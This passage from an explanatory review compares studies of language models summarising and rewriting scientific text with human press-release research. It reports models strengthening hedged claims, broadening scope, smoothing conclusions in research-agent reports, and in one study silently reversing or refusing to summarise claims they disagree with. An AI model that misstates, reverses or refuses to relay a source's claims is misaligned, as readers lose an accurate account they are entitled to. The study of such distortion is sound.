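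Most of the changes replaced a statement about a particular group with a generic claim. GPT-4 Turbo did this in 51 of its 200 plain summaries, and turned a description into advice in only 5. Many changes were subtler than the dulaglutide case. Utrecht University's public announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective".

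People can easily overstate their sources too, as the announcement shows. Utrecht University says that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is the highest for any combination of model and prompt, and it measures how many more summaries than abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The researchers did not test whether those conclusions were accurate. The announcement's headline is also in the present tense, so the study's coders would probably have classed it as generalised.

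### The comparison with expert summaries

Perhaps nobody could shorten a clinical article without broadening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee tested this with *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarise new medical research for other specialists. They compared its summaries of the 100 full-length articles with the summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of the same articles.

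The models' summaries were significantly more likely to contain a generalised conclusion than the articles (odds ratio 6.72) or the specialists' summaries in *Journal Watch* (odds ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain one. This is the best evidence in the study that shortening a text does not fully explain the models' broad claims, since people shortened the same articles without a detectable increase in such claims.

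The figure of 4.85 averages over very different systems. Against *Journal Watch*, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Half of the 600 summaries came from ChatGPT-4, because the team had it summarise every article three times to check whether its behaviour was stable. The comparison included no Claude models, although they had stayed closest to the abstracts. A different mix of models could have produced a much smaller or larger number.

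The human comparison group was also narrow. *Journal Watch* authors know the field and write for readers who will notice an inflated claim. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate, and that the prompts gave the models no role or audience. A model told to write for specialists might have been more careful. The result therefore shows that some models did worse than a careful group of experts, not that models do worse than people in general.

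### Greater certainty in rewritten sentences

All ten models in that study were available by March 2025, and it coded for scope, not hedges. Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026 and examined certainty directly. They used single sentences because these leave a model little room to drop or invent content, which makes a change in certainty easier to isolate.

The team took 397 scientific findings from SPICED, a data set that pairs sentences from research papers with news and social media versions, and 800 medical sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. They chose half of the medical sentences for sounding certain and half for sounding uncertain. Five models paraphrased both sets. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and simplified the medical sentences.

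The next table gives certainty distortion (CD) for each task, followed by the ratio of strengthening to weakening in each subject.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplify | Ratio, science | Ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
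| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In seven of the ten combinations of model and subject, the model strengthened sentences at least 1.5 times as often as it weakened them. The ratio was usually between 1.5 and 2, and 1.5 is a modest lean towards strengthening. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 strengthened and weakened science sentences about equally often, and Llama 3.3 weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them.

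Some of the changes are still striking. Gemini paraphrased one paper's "We show" that a single meal had a long-lasting impact as "Our analysis proves". In another paper, the culture of a medical specialty "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic decisions, but Claude wrote that the specialty's norms heavily influence them. News rewrites added stock phrases from science journalism. Given a sentence in which studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can help a wound regenerate, Claude, Gemini and Qwen each wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this, while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence".

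Belem and colleagues tested whether the models' tendency to strengthen claims was an artefact of the source sentences. A heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain, so if the data contained many of these, a model that made random changes would appear to strengthen claims. The researchers ranked the scientific findings by certainty, compared the bottom 100 with the top 100, and found a pattern that random changes would not produce. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50–75% of the least certain findings but weakened only 20–50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that already sounded most certain.

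The retrained certainty scorer provides a further check because it works differently from the judge model, and the two methods agree on the general direction. Although the scorer tends to miss strengthening, it found more strengthening than weakening in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It rated 27% of Gemini's paraphrases of scientific findings as stronger than the source and 9% as weaker. The exception was GPT-5.4 nano's scientific paraphrases, where weakening was slightly more common. The two methods disagree about Llama 3.3's radiology sentences, which the scorer rated as mostly strengthened, so that model's apparent caution there may depend on the measure.

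#### Whole abstracts and reports

Because people rarely ask a model to paraphrase a single sentence, Belem and colleagues repeated the test on 500 abstracts from 2020, chosen so that the texts would be human-written, and on the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. The models rephrased each abstract in full and summarised it in one sentence, as a researcher might for a literature review. The judge compared the certainty of each claim that it could match between source and rewrite.

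The models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the matched claims from abstracts, a smaller share than for single sentences, but the changes favoured strengthening much more heavily. Strengthening was between 3.1 times (GPT-5.4 nano) and 11.3 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) as common as weakening. In the radiology reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2–5% of sentences, and the ratio of strengthening to weakening ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

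These figures would be the strongest evidence for the view, but no one has fully validated the document-level measure against human ratings. For radiology, the team built 160 pairs with a known direction of change and found that the judge's assessments generally matched that direction, but they had also used those pairs to refine the judge's instructions. They had no similar test set for the abstracts, where the high ratios occur.

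The ratios are also sensitive to small errors because weakening was so rare. Claude Haiku 4.5 strengthened 21% of the matched claims and weakened about 2%. If the judge had missed half of the weakened claims, the true ratio would be closer to 6 than to 11. Even with an error of that size, it is reasonable to conclude that these models strengthen claims in abstracts more often than they weaken them, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

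Of the ten models Peters and Chin-Yee tested, Llama 3.3 70B was by far the most prone to widening the scope of claims. In this study, however, it strengthened single scientific findings as often as it weakened them. The results may differ partly because a model can widen a claim's scope and still keep its hedges. The task probably matters too, since the same model strengthened claims 3.6 times as often as it weakened them when it worked on whole abstracts.

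### Smoothed conclusions in research reports

A reader can check a paraphrase or summary against its one source. Checking a research agent's report takes far longer because it draws on ten or twenty. Singha Roy and colleagues gave seven research agents 125 questions, chosen from four benchmarks because they require synthesising many documents. They scored nearly 5,700 conclusions from the reports for claim smoothing.

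Four of the systems were general models with web search: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini Deep Research is a commercial product for writing reports, and DR Tulu and QUEST are open systems for the same purpose. The table pools the published results for each system. A score of 3 or more means material smoothing, and 4 or more means severe smoothing.

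| System | Scored 3 or more, all benchmarks | Range across benchmarks | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 25–27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | 23–32% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 45–54% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56% | 46–60% | 6% |
| QUEST | 61% | 55–73% | 16% |
| DR Tulu | 63% | 59–68% | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 91% | 85–93% | 33% |

Even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions. Gemini Deep Research overstated nine in ten, and a third of its conclusions needed more than a change of wording. Its reports were also longer and cited more documents, but these differences don't explain much of the gap. On the largest benchmark, its reports had a median of 4,860 words and cited 39 documents on average, against 1,828 words and 9 documents for Luna. Within any one system, reports that cited more documents did not consistently overstate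 more, and longer reports overstated only slightly more.

The judge that produced these scores, GPT-5, is an OpenAI model and might have favoured OpenAI's reports. The 73 claims that people also rated offer some reassurance, because the other raters also scored Gemini's claims above Luna's. The gap on the five-point scale was 1.3 points for GPT-5, about 1.5 for judges from Google and Anthropic, and about 0.75 for the human annotator. Gemini Deep Research probably does smooth more than GPT-5.6, though by less than the table suggests.

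The shares may be too high as well. If only 62% of the high scores are right, as in the annotator's check, the shares would fall to about 17% for the GPT-5.6 systems and 57% for Gemini, not counting any smoothed claims the judge missed. Those rates are still high for the sentences a reader is most likely to remember.

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns that recur across systems:

- Unsupported composition joins separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested. One report named three techniques for reducing a model's computing load and concluded that using them together "ensures" that very large models can run without a matching rise in delay. The sources showed that each technique can save computation in some settings. None had tested the three together, and each can add costs of its own. The judge scored this claim 3.
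- Scope expansion removes the conditions from a real result. A report stated that models based on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. The evidence came from particular comparisons of image models. Such models often have as many parameters as their rivals or more, and can overfit more when data are scarce. This claim scored 4.
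- Premature closure presents an open problem as solved. One report discussed federated distillation, which lets institutions train a model together without pooling their private data. It claimed that the method "fundamentally resolves" the difficulty that each institution's data look different, while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the sources, performance still falls as the data diverge, and privacy attacks remain possible. This claim scored 5, the worst score.

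The study found a kind of overstatement that the sentence-level tests could not have detected. It is weaker evidence that models overstate more often than they understate, because its method cannot record conclusions that are too cautious.

No developer's models do well in all three studies. The Claude models stayed closest to their sources in the work by Peters and Chin-Yee, and Utrecht University relayed the researchers' advice to use them for summaries. A year later, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of three-quarters of its news rewrites, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 smoothed about half of their conclusions. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o summarised poorly in the earlier work, but GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.6 later had low rates of these changes. The tendency to overstate is therefore not limited to one company's models, and a good result for one model is weak evidence of how its successor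 will do or how it will do on a different task.

### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If models remove hedges when they rewrite, and researchers use models to polish their papers, then published papers should contain fewer hedges than they used to. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, looked for this change in 44,946 papers from four leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They counted uses of ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", in the abstracts of 16,754 papers from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 28,192 from after it.

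Hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Words such as "demonstrate", "outperform" and "prove" barely changed, going from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words. Two of the conferences have papers from both periods, and hedges fell at both, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so the overall drop is not just a result of adding new conferences to the later group.

The fall is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. These abstracts average 177 words, so the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

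Jang and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with models removing cautious language. They argue that if researchers had simply become bolder, assertive words should have become more common as hedges declined. This argument is suggestive, but a change in subject matter could produce the same result. A paper that introduces a new benchmark needs less speculation than one that proposes why a method works. If benchmark papers became more common after 2022, hedges would decline without any rise in words like "prove", even if no one had used a model. The analysis did not adjust for topic or for paper length, which grew by almost half.

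A comparison of two periods also cannot show when the decline began. Hedges may already have been getting rarer in 2020 and 2021, in which case some of the drop would have happened without ChatGPT. Because researchers took up the new tools gradually, a year-by-year series in which hedges fell as use rose would be stronger evidence than a comparison of the periods before and after the release. Comparing authors who used a model with similar authors who did not would be better still, but the data set does not record who used one.

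The fall may also be too large for direct editing by models to explain alone. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that, by September 2024, models had substantially modified about 22.5% of abstracts in computer science. If that share applied to the whole later period, the modified abstracts would have to contain almost no hedges to account for a 22.8% fall. None of the rewriting experiments found losses on that scale. Use of models may have been heavier at these conferences, or may have grown quickly in 2025. Otherwise, something besides direct editing must have contributed, perhaps authors imitating the style of the models they read.

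## The view that models distort in both directions

Researchers have found that models sometimes weaken claims as well as overstate them. Models have also added doubts that weren't in the source, refused to report claims, and replaced claims with their opposites. If such errors are common, overstatement is one part of a wider failure to report what a source says. Readers could correct for a model that always overstated by discounting every summary a little, but no fixed discount works if the same model overstates one paper and understates the next.

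### Models that weaken more than they strengthen

The five main models that Belem and colleagues tested included two exceptions to the upward lean, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, whose errors on scientific findings were balanced. A clearer exception appears among the larger models that the team tried on two of the tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy, it changed the certainty of 46.1% of them and strengthened 15.1%. The weakened share follows by subtraction:

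> 46.1% − 15.1% = 31.0%

GPT-5.4 therefore weakened about two findings for each one it strengthened. The subtraction works only if every changed pair counts as either stronger or weaker, and the published radiology figures confirm that it does. GPT-5.4 nano changed 25.8% of paraphrased sentences and 12.5% of simplified ones, an average of 19.15%. Subtracting the 4.8% it weakened leaves 14.35% strengthened, 3.0 times as many, which matches the paper's ratio. The same calculation reproduces the published ratios for the other four main models.

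Subtraction also gives the weakened share for all eight models in that comparison:

| Model | News: stronger | News: weaker | Radiology paraphrase: stronger | Radiology paraphrase: weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
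| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Every model weakened between 20% and 31% of the news rewrites and strengthened between 15% and 50%, so the models differ mainly in how often they strengthen. Judge error is unlikely to explain this much weakening, because an earlier version of the judge rarely reported weakening where there was none in testing. However, GPT-5.4 mini was both judge and rewriter, so its own row is less trustworthy.

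The direction of a model's distortion also varies with the type of text. GPT-5.4 mostly weakened claims when rewriting news, but in radiology it strengthened them almost six times as often as it weakened them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern.

### Documents that a model disagrees with

These counts show that models weaken claims, but not which claims they weaken. Zahraei and colleagues tested whether a model changes claims it takes to be false. They wrote 940 pairs of documents from templates averaging 264 words. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study run by many institutions. The two documents in a pair are identical except that one makes a claim the models agree with, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other makes a claim they disagree with, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. If a model reports one version less faithfully, the claim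 must be the reason.

Each model summarised every document in one sentence. The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

> gap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees − share when it disagrees

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the two shares were 99.0% and 66.7%, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. This was the largest of the 22 gaps that the team measured with a plain request for a summary. The 22 systems were checkpoints, or saved versions of models, and several were the same model at different stages of training. All the gaps were positive. The smallest, 3.8 points, was for an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu-3 that its developers had fine-tuned without safety data. Even this checkpoint summarised the agreeable document faithfully but not the disagreeable one in 70 pairs, and did the reverse in 35, a split that would rarely occur by chance.

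Larger models tended to have wider gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points with 70 billion. Lack of skill does not explain the gaps, because every checkpoint summarised at least 94% of the agreeable documents faithfully.

#### Eight kinds of output

A judge model sorted each summary into one of eight types, and the first two in the table count as faithful. The last two columns show how often Tulu-3 70B produced each type before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training stage that uses preferred and rejected answers. Both columns cover the 386 disagreeable documents on safety topics, which assert health misinformation, false science or social stereotypes.

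| Output | What the summary does | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | Reports the claim at its original strength | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Separate disclaimer | Reports the claim, then adds a clearly marked note of disagreement | 0% | 0% |
| Hedging | Turns "confirmed" into "claims" or "suggests" | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Editorial label | Inserts a word such as "falsely" or "debunked" | 0% | 7.3% |
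| Appended correction | Reports the claim, then contradicts it with "however" | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Reframing | Treats the document as satire, fiction or a thought experiment | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | Declines to summarise | 0% | 0% |
| Silent reversal | Reports the opposite claim as the document's own | 6.2% | 46.9% |

Added hedges are thus a small part of the errors, and silent reversals grew far more. One document asserted that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. The prompt told GPT-4o to report only what the document stated, but it wrote that an international study had found consistent evidence refuting this claim. The summary is closer to the truth, but it attributes to the researchers the opposite of the finding in the document. It also sounds as certain as the original, so a test that compared only expressed certainty could miss the error.

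Other models failed differently. On the same safety documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim in only 1.3% of summaries. GPT-4o reversed the claim in 14.5%, hedged it in 11.7% and added a label such as "falsely" in 9.6%. Gemma-3 27B attached a separate disclaimer to 24.4%. Readers who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, but they have no reason to check a summary that reverses the claim.

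Five people labelled 100 outputs to check the judge, and their majority verdict on whether an output was faithful matched the judge's every time. Agreement was much higher than in studies of certainty, probably because a reversal or refusal is easier to spot than a slightly firmer verb. However, all 100 outputs came from one model.

#### Where the gap disappears

The size of the gap depends on the topic. It averaged 30.7 points on safety topics and 16.8 on plain facts and mathematics, where a disagreeable document might give the wrong integral of x³. Errors like that are harmless, so harm avoidance cannot explain the whole effect. On 306 pairs about contested subjects, such as immigration policy or the nature of consciousness, the gap averaged −0.4 points, and every checkpoint was within 5 points of zero.

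Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a source only when it holds a confident belief to the contrary. Their results fit this conclusion, but the argument depends on how they grouped the topics. One of the "contested" pairs contrasts the brutality of slavery in the American South with the claim that it gave enslaved people food, shelter and protection, and a model is unlikely to be undecided about that. Belem and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between what models believed and how they shifted certainty in ordinary scientific findings, which counts against a general role for belief.

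### How the gap grows during training

For four models, the team could measure the gap after each stage of post-training. The final stage in this table is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
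| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. The final stage narrowed it in two models and left it almost unchanged in the other two, although the paper's introduction describes it as growing at every stage.

Zahraei and colleagues also write that DPO "trains away the hedges and disclaimers" that would have made the change visible, but their figures for Tulu-3 70B don't support this. Before DPO, the model rarely hedged on safety topics and never added a disclaimer, and afterwards it hedged slightly more. DPO seems to have made it reverse claims that it had previously reported faithfully.

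To test whether safety examples caused the gap, the team ran the Tulu-3 training process on a Llama 3.1 8B base model twice, with and without the safety data. Without that data, the gap after DPO fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety topics but rose from 20.8 to 25.0 on facts and mathematics, so the overall gap barely changed, from 21.8 to 20.2. Safety data explains some of the unfaithfulness on safety topics, but most of the gap remained without it. The evidence that alignment training is to blame is weaker than the paper's title suggests, unless "alignment" includes all training on preferences.

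The preference pairs do affect the gap. The team rebuilt the pairs for Tulu-3 8B so that the preferred answer was always a faithful summary of a disagreeable document, then reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether the retrained model lost any safety or capability.

### Firm claims and everyday claims

The test documents were firmly worded, with verbs such as "confirmed" and "proved". A summary could hardly make such claims sound more certain, so the design can detect weakening and reversal but almost no strengthening. It also cannot show whether a model that disbelieves a hedged claim is most likely to delete the "may", add a second hedge or reverse the claim.

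Less formal text produced a very different mix of errors. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. With a plain request, the models summarised 37% to 46% of the posts unfaithfully. Hedging was the most common fault, appearing in 23% to 34% of summaries. Silent reversal appeared in only 2 of 4,592 responses across two kinds of prompt. The team suggests that casual posts assert their claims less forcefully than institutional reports, and that this leads models to soften the claims instead of reversing them.

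The hedging figures for the posts probably overstate distortion. The judge is instructed to count "claims" and "according to the document" as hedges when they replace a firmer statement, but a person summarising a Reddit post would properly write that the author "claims" something. This rule has little effect on the paired test because it applies equally to both versions. The posts have no agreeable version to compare against, so doubt about the claim can't be separated from ordinary attribution.

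Asking a model to reason step by step before summarising also changed how often it hedged, reversed or dismissed claims. Across all topics, Tulu-3 70B after DPO hedged 13.0% of disagreeable documents, up from 3.6%, and reversed 11.1%, down from 23.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much less faithful. It reported only 10.3% of disagreeable claims as written, often dismissing the document as fabricated. It also became suspicious of documents whose claims it accepted, and reported only 42.4% of those claims faithfully. Whether a model shows its disagreement as a hedge, a reversal or a dismissal thus depends partly on the prompt and the style of the source.

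### Essays that lose their position

People who write with a model's help may also end up with a weaker position than they started with. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They barred 45 from using a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, which about half of them used heavily to generate text. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among these heavy users than in the group without a model.

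The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but the participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, in which case their essays would have been more neutral even without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

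A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem by using existing texts, 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021. Three models revised the essays, and the researchers compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, towards support for self-driving cars. So models do not always pull a text towards neutrality.

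Even when asked to correct grammar, a model could alter a conclusion. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku strengthened the claim by deleting "perhaps", then limited it by adding that it would hold only until the cars could be introduced efficiently. But both experiments measure the position an essay takes, not how sure it sounds. A for-or-against classifier would call an essay neutral even if its writer were emphatic that money has no consistent effect on happiness.

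### Research agents that withdrew their own claims

If models always tended to make the boldest available claim, we would expect an agent to exaggerate when writing up its own experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' work, and both reviewers rejected it.

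The agents began with ambitious, marketable claims but dropped them when early experiments failed, and reported negative results instead. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Seven of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to cherry-pick its results. The team reviewed the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to support a better story.

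More caution did not make the papers more accurate or easier to use. One reviewer called the paper on chatbot personas "dense and heavily hedged", so much so that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. The other paper was about how to detect unexpected data given to models that make predictions from tables. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer called this overstatement of a negative result "a huge leap".

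The case studies are indirect evidence about rewriting, because the agents reported their own work and had no source to preserve. Kirgis and colleagues also told the agents to seek reviews and required them to produce a paper, which probably encouraged caveats and negative conclusions. The study covers only two research questions and five runs, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about tables also ended in a negative finding.

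### Which findings fit the overstatement view

Some of these results are compatible with a general lean towards overstatement. Two models with balanced errors don't refute a claim about most models, particularly as both mostly strengthened claims when they rewrote whole abstracts. The agent's sweeping negative conclusion is itself an overstatement. Even the results from the paired documents may be compatible with overstatement on average, because Zahraei and colleagues filled half of the documents with claims chosen to provoke disagreement. Most papers that people ask a model to summarise contain nothing it would reject. Models could therefore usually strengthen tentative claims and still weaken or reverse the occasional claim they reject.

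The news rewrites are harder to reconcile with that view. GPT-5.4 weakened ordinary scientific findings twice as often as it strengthened them, and even the models with the strongest tendency to overstate weakened a fifth or more of them. A tendency to overstate can describe the average error, but a reader can't use it to correct a particular sentence.

Silent reversal fits neither direction, because the summary reports a different claim instead of stating the source's claim with too much confidence or too much caution. This error may matter most when research is surprising. The test used false or offensive claims, but a model that had learned an old consensus would presumably also reverse a true result that overturned it.

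## The view that rewriting shifts certainty, whoever does it

People overstated research findings long before language models existed, and press officers and journalists still do, so some of the changes described so far may come from the task of rewriting and not from the model. News writing favours firm verbs such as "discover", and short texts leave less room for qualifiers. The evidence also sometimes justifies a broad statement, in which case a summary that makes one may not be a mistake.

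It is easy to show that people change certainty too, but harder to show that models do no worse, because people and models would have to rewrite the same texts under the same instructions. Belem and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. The models did worse than people in the nearest substitute, the *Journal Watch* comparison, but it measured scope rather than certainty, and its human writers were specialists.

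### Exaggeration in press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the journal papers they described and 668 resulting news stories. They looked for advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's when the research was correlational, and conclusions about humans drawn from work on animals, cells or simulations.

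Coders graded causal claims on a seven-level scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A press release counted as exaggerated if its headline or opening sentences made a stronger claim than any in the paper's abstract or discussion.

| Type of claim | Exaggerated press releases | News exaggerated when the release was | News exaggerated when the release was not |
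|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% of 213 | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% of 182 | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from non-human research | 36% of 105 | 86% | 10% |

Each percentage covers only the releases to which the question applied, not all 462. The pattern suggests that much of the exaggeration in health news starts in the universities, where scientists usually approve the releases. It doesn't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration from the releases, since a paper that is easy to overstate could mislead a press officer and a reporter separately. Exaggeration also didn't clearly increase coverage, since newspapers covered 57% of the releases with inflated causal claims and 50% of the others, a gap that chance could explain.

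When Sumner and colleagues later applied the same method to 534 press releases from leading journals, they found lower rates of exaggeration, 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims. They suggested that writers aiming for simpler, more direct language and shorter sentences may strengthen claims without meaning to. This supports the view that rewriting shifts certainty whoever does it, because people often ask models for that kind of writing.

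The rates vary too much, however, for exaggeration to be an unavoidable result of rewriting. Journals inflated causal claims about two-thirds as often as universities did. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that the university rate later fell. News stories can also keep caveats. When a release included a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the resulting stories had one, compared with 10% when the release had none.

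Like SmoothScore, these studies count only overstatement. A press release that toned its paper down would score the same as one that matched it. The studies therefore show that people often exaggerate, but not whether people exaggerate more often than they understate.

### Human reports in both directions

Other studies of human writers give less support to the idea that rewriting generally increases certainty. Brechman, Lee and Cappella (2009), in *Lost in Translation?*, compared 23 press releases about the genetics of cancer, smoking and obesity with 71 news stories based on them. They expected the stories to make genes sound more decisive than the releases did, as earlier research had reported, but found no clear trend in that direction. Faults usually blamed on journalists, such as missing qualifications and phrases like "fat gene", were already in the releases.

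The same three researchers then asked 40 graduate students in genetics how fairly the claims in the releases and stories represented the original research in 20 journal articles (*Distorting Genetic Research about Cancer*, 2011). The students judged the claims in the releases more representative than those in the news. News stories may therefore depart further from the science without becoming consistently more deterministic.

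Wührl and colleagues compared individual findings, so their data can show changes either way. Certainty rose in 33.0% of the findings reported in news stories and 32.9% of those reported in tweets. Since it changed in 60% of all pairs, it must have fallen in about 27%:

> 60% − 33% = 27%

By this measure, people strengthened findings only about 1.2 times as often as they weakened them. The raters agreed poorly, and random errors pull such a ratio towards 1, so the true ratio could be higher.

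A single report can also strengthen a claim in some ways and weaken it in others. One paper in their data described how fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight correlated with the adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The report said that parents who talk to their kids about weight "could" cause eating disorders. It widened the scope from fathers to parents and turned a correlation into a cause, but the added "could" made it sound less certain than the paper.

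Scope shifted more consistently than certainty did. The report was broader than the paper in 42.5% of the news pairs and narrower in 28.5%. Tweets were broader in 67.4% of pairs and narrower in 16.5%.

Belem and colleagues summarise the human evidence as showing that around 30% of findings are inflated as they pass between media outlets. That figure is close to some of these results, but it combines measures that aren't comparable. The journal releases exaggerated 21% to 23% of the time, on a measure that compared whole documents. The 33% from Wührl and colleagues is the share of matched findings reported with more certainty, and almost as many were reported with less. *Lost in Translation?*, which Belem and colleagues also cite, found no clear trend towards stronger claims in the news. None of these numbers can be used as the human baseline for judging a model.

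### Journalists and models on the same findings

SPICED, the collection that supplied the scientific findings for Belem and colleagues' experiments, allows a closer comparison. It pairs each finding with a matching sentence from a human-written news story, and the team ran the same judge model on those sentences. The judge detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites. Taken at face value, the models changed certainty roughly two to three times as often as the journalists.

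Belem and colleagues describe this as a check on magnitude, not a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole articles and could put a qualification in the next sentence, while the models had to fit everything into a single sentence. The journalists may also have had context from elsewhere in the paper.

The way the pairs were chosen probably also makes the journalists look better than they should. News sentences were included only if they scored at least 4 out of 5 for how closely their content matched the finding. Those that changed a finding substantially would have been more likely to be excluded, whereas every model rewrite counted.

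This selection could account for the gap between the journalists and the best model, but it is a less plausible explanation for the gap with the worst. A rough estimate assumes that the journalists changed the certainty of every sentence that dropped out. Their overall rate would then equal that of GPT-5.4 nano, the lowest of the five models, if 27% of all their sentences had dropped out, and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the highest, if 68% had.

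The 23.9% is also far below the 60% that Wührl and colleagues found for human reports from the same collection. Their sample included tweets and left out nearly identical pairs, which removed many cases where nothing could have changed. Their raters also scored each text separately, so a disagreement between raters could look like a change in the text. Comparing their 60% with the models' rates would make people and models look equally unreliable, mainly because the methods differ.

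### News style and shorter sentences

Models could have learned firm verbs from the journalism in their training data, and in the news task they were told to write a sentence that a *New York Times* journalist might publish. Belem and colleagues reply that copying journalists' habit of strengthening claims is still unfaithful to the source. That seems right, since someone who requests news style hasn't asked for the finding to change.

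News style also accounts for only part of the shift. When the same models paraphrased the findings with no mention of news, they still changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of them. Each model's rate was about two-thirds to nine-tenths of its rate for news.

The prompt for paraphrasing science, though, told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushes them to replace "may" or "suggest" even when the original word is best. A person given that instruction might change certainty too. The prompt for paraphrasing single radiology sentences had no such rule, and the models still changed the certainty of 24.3% to 38.3% of them. The rule may have contributed to the higher rate for science, but models evidently distort certainty without it too.

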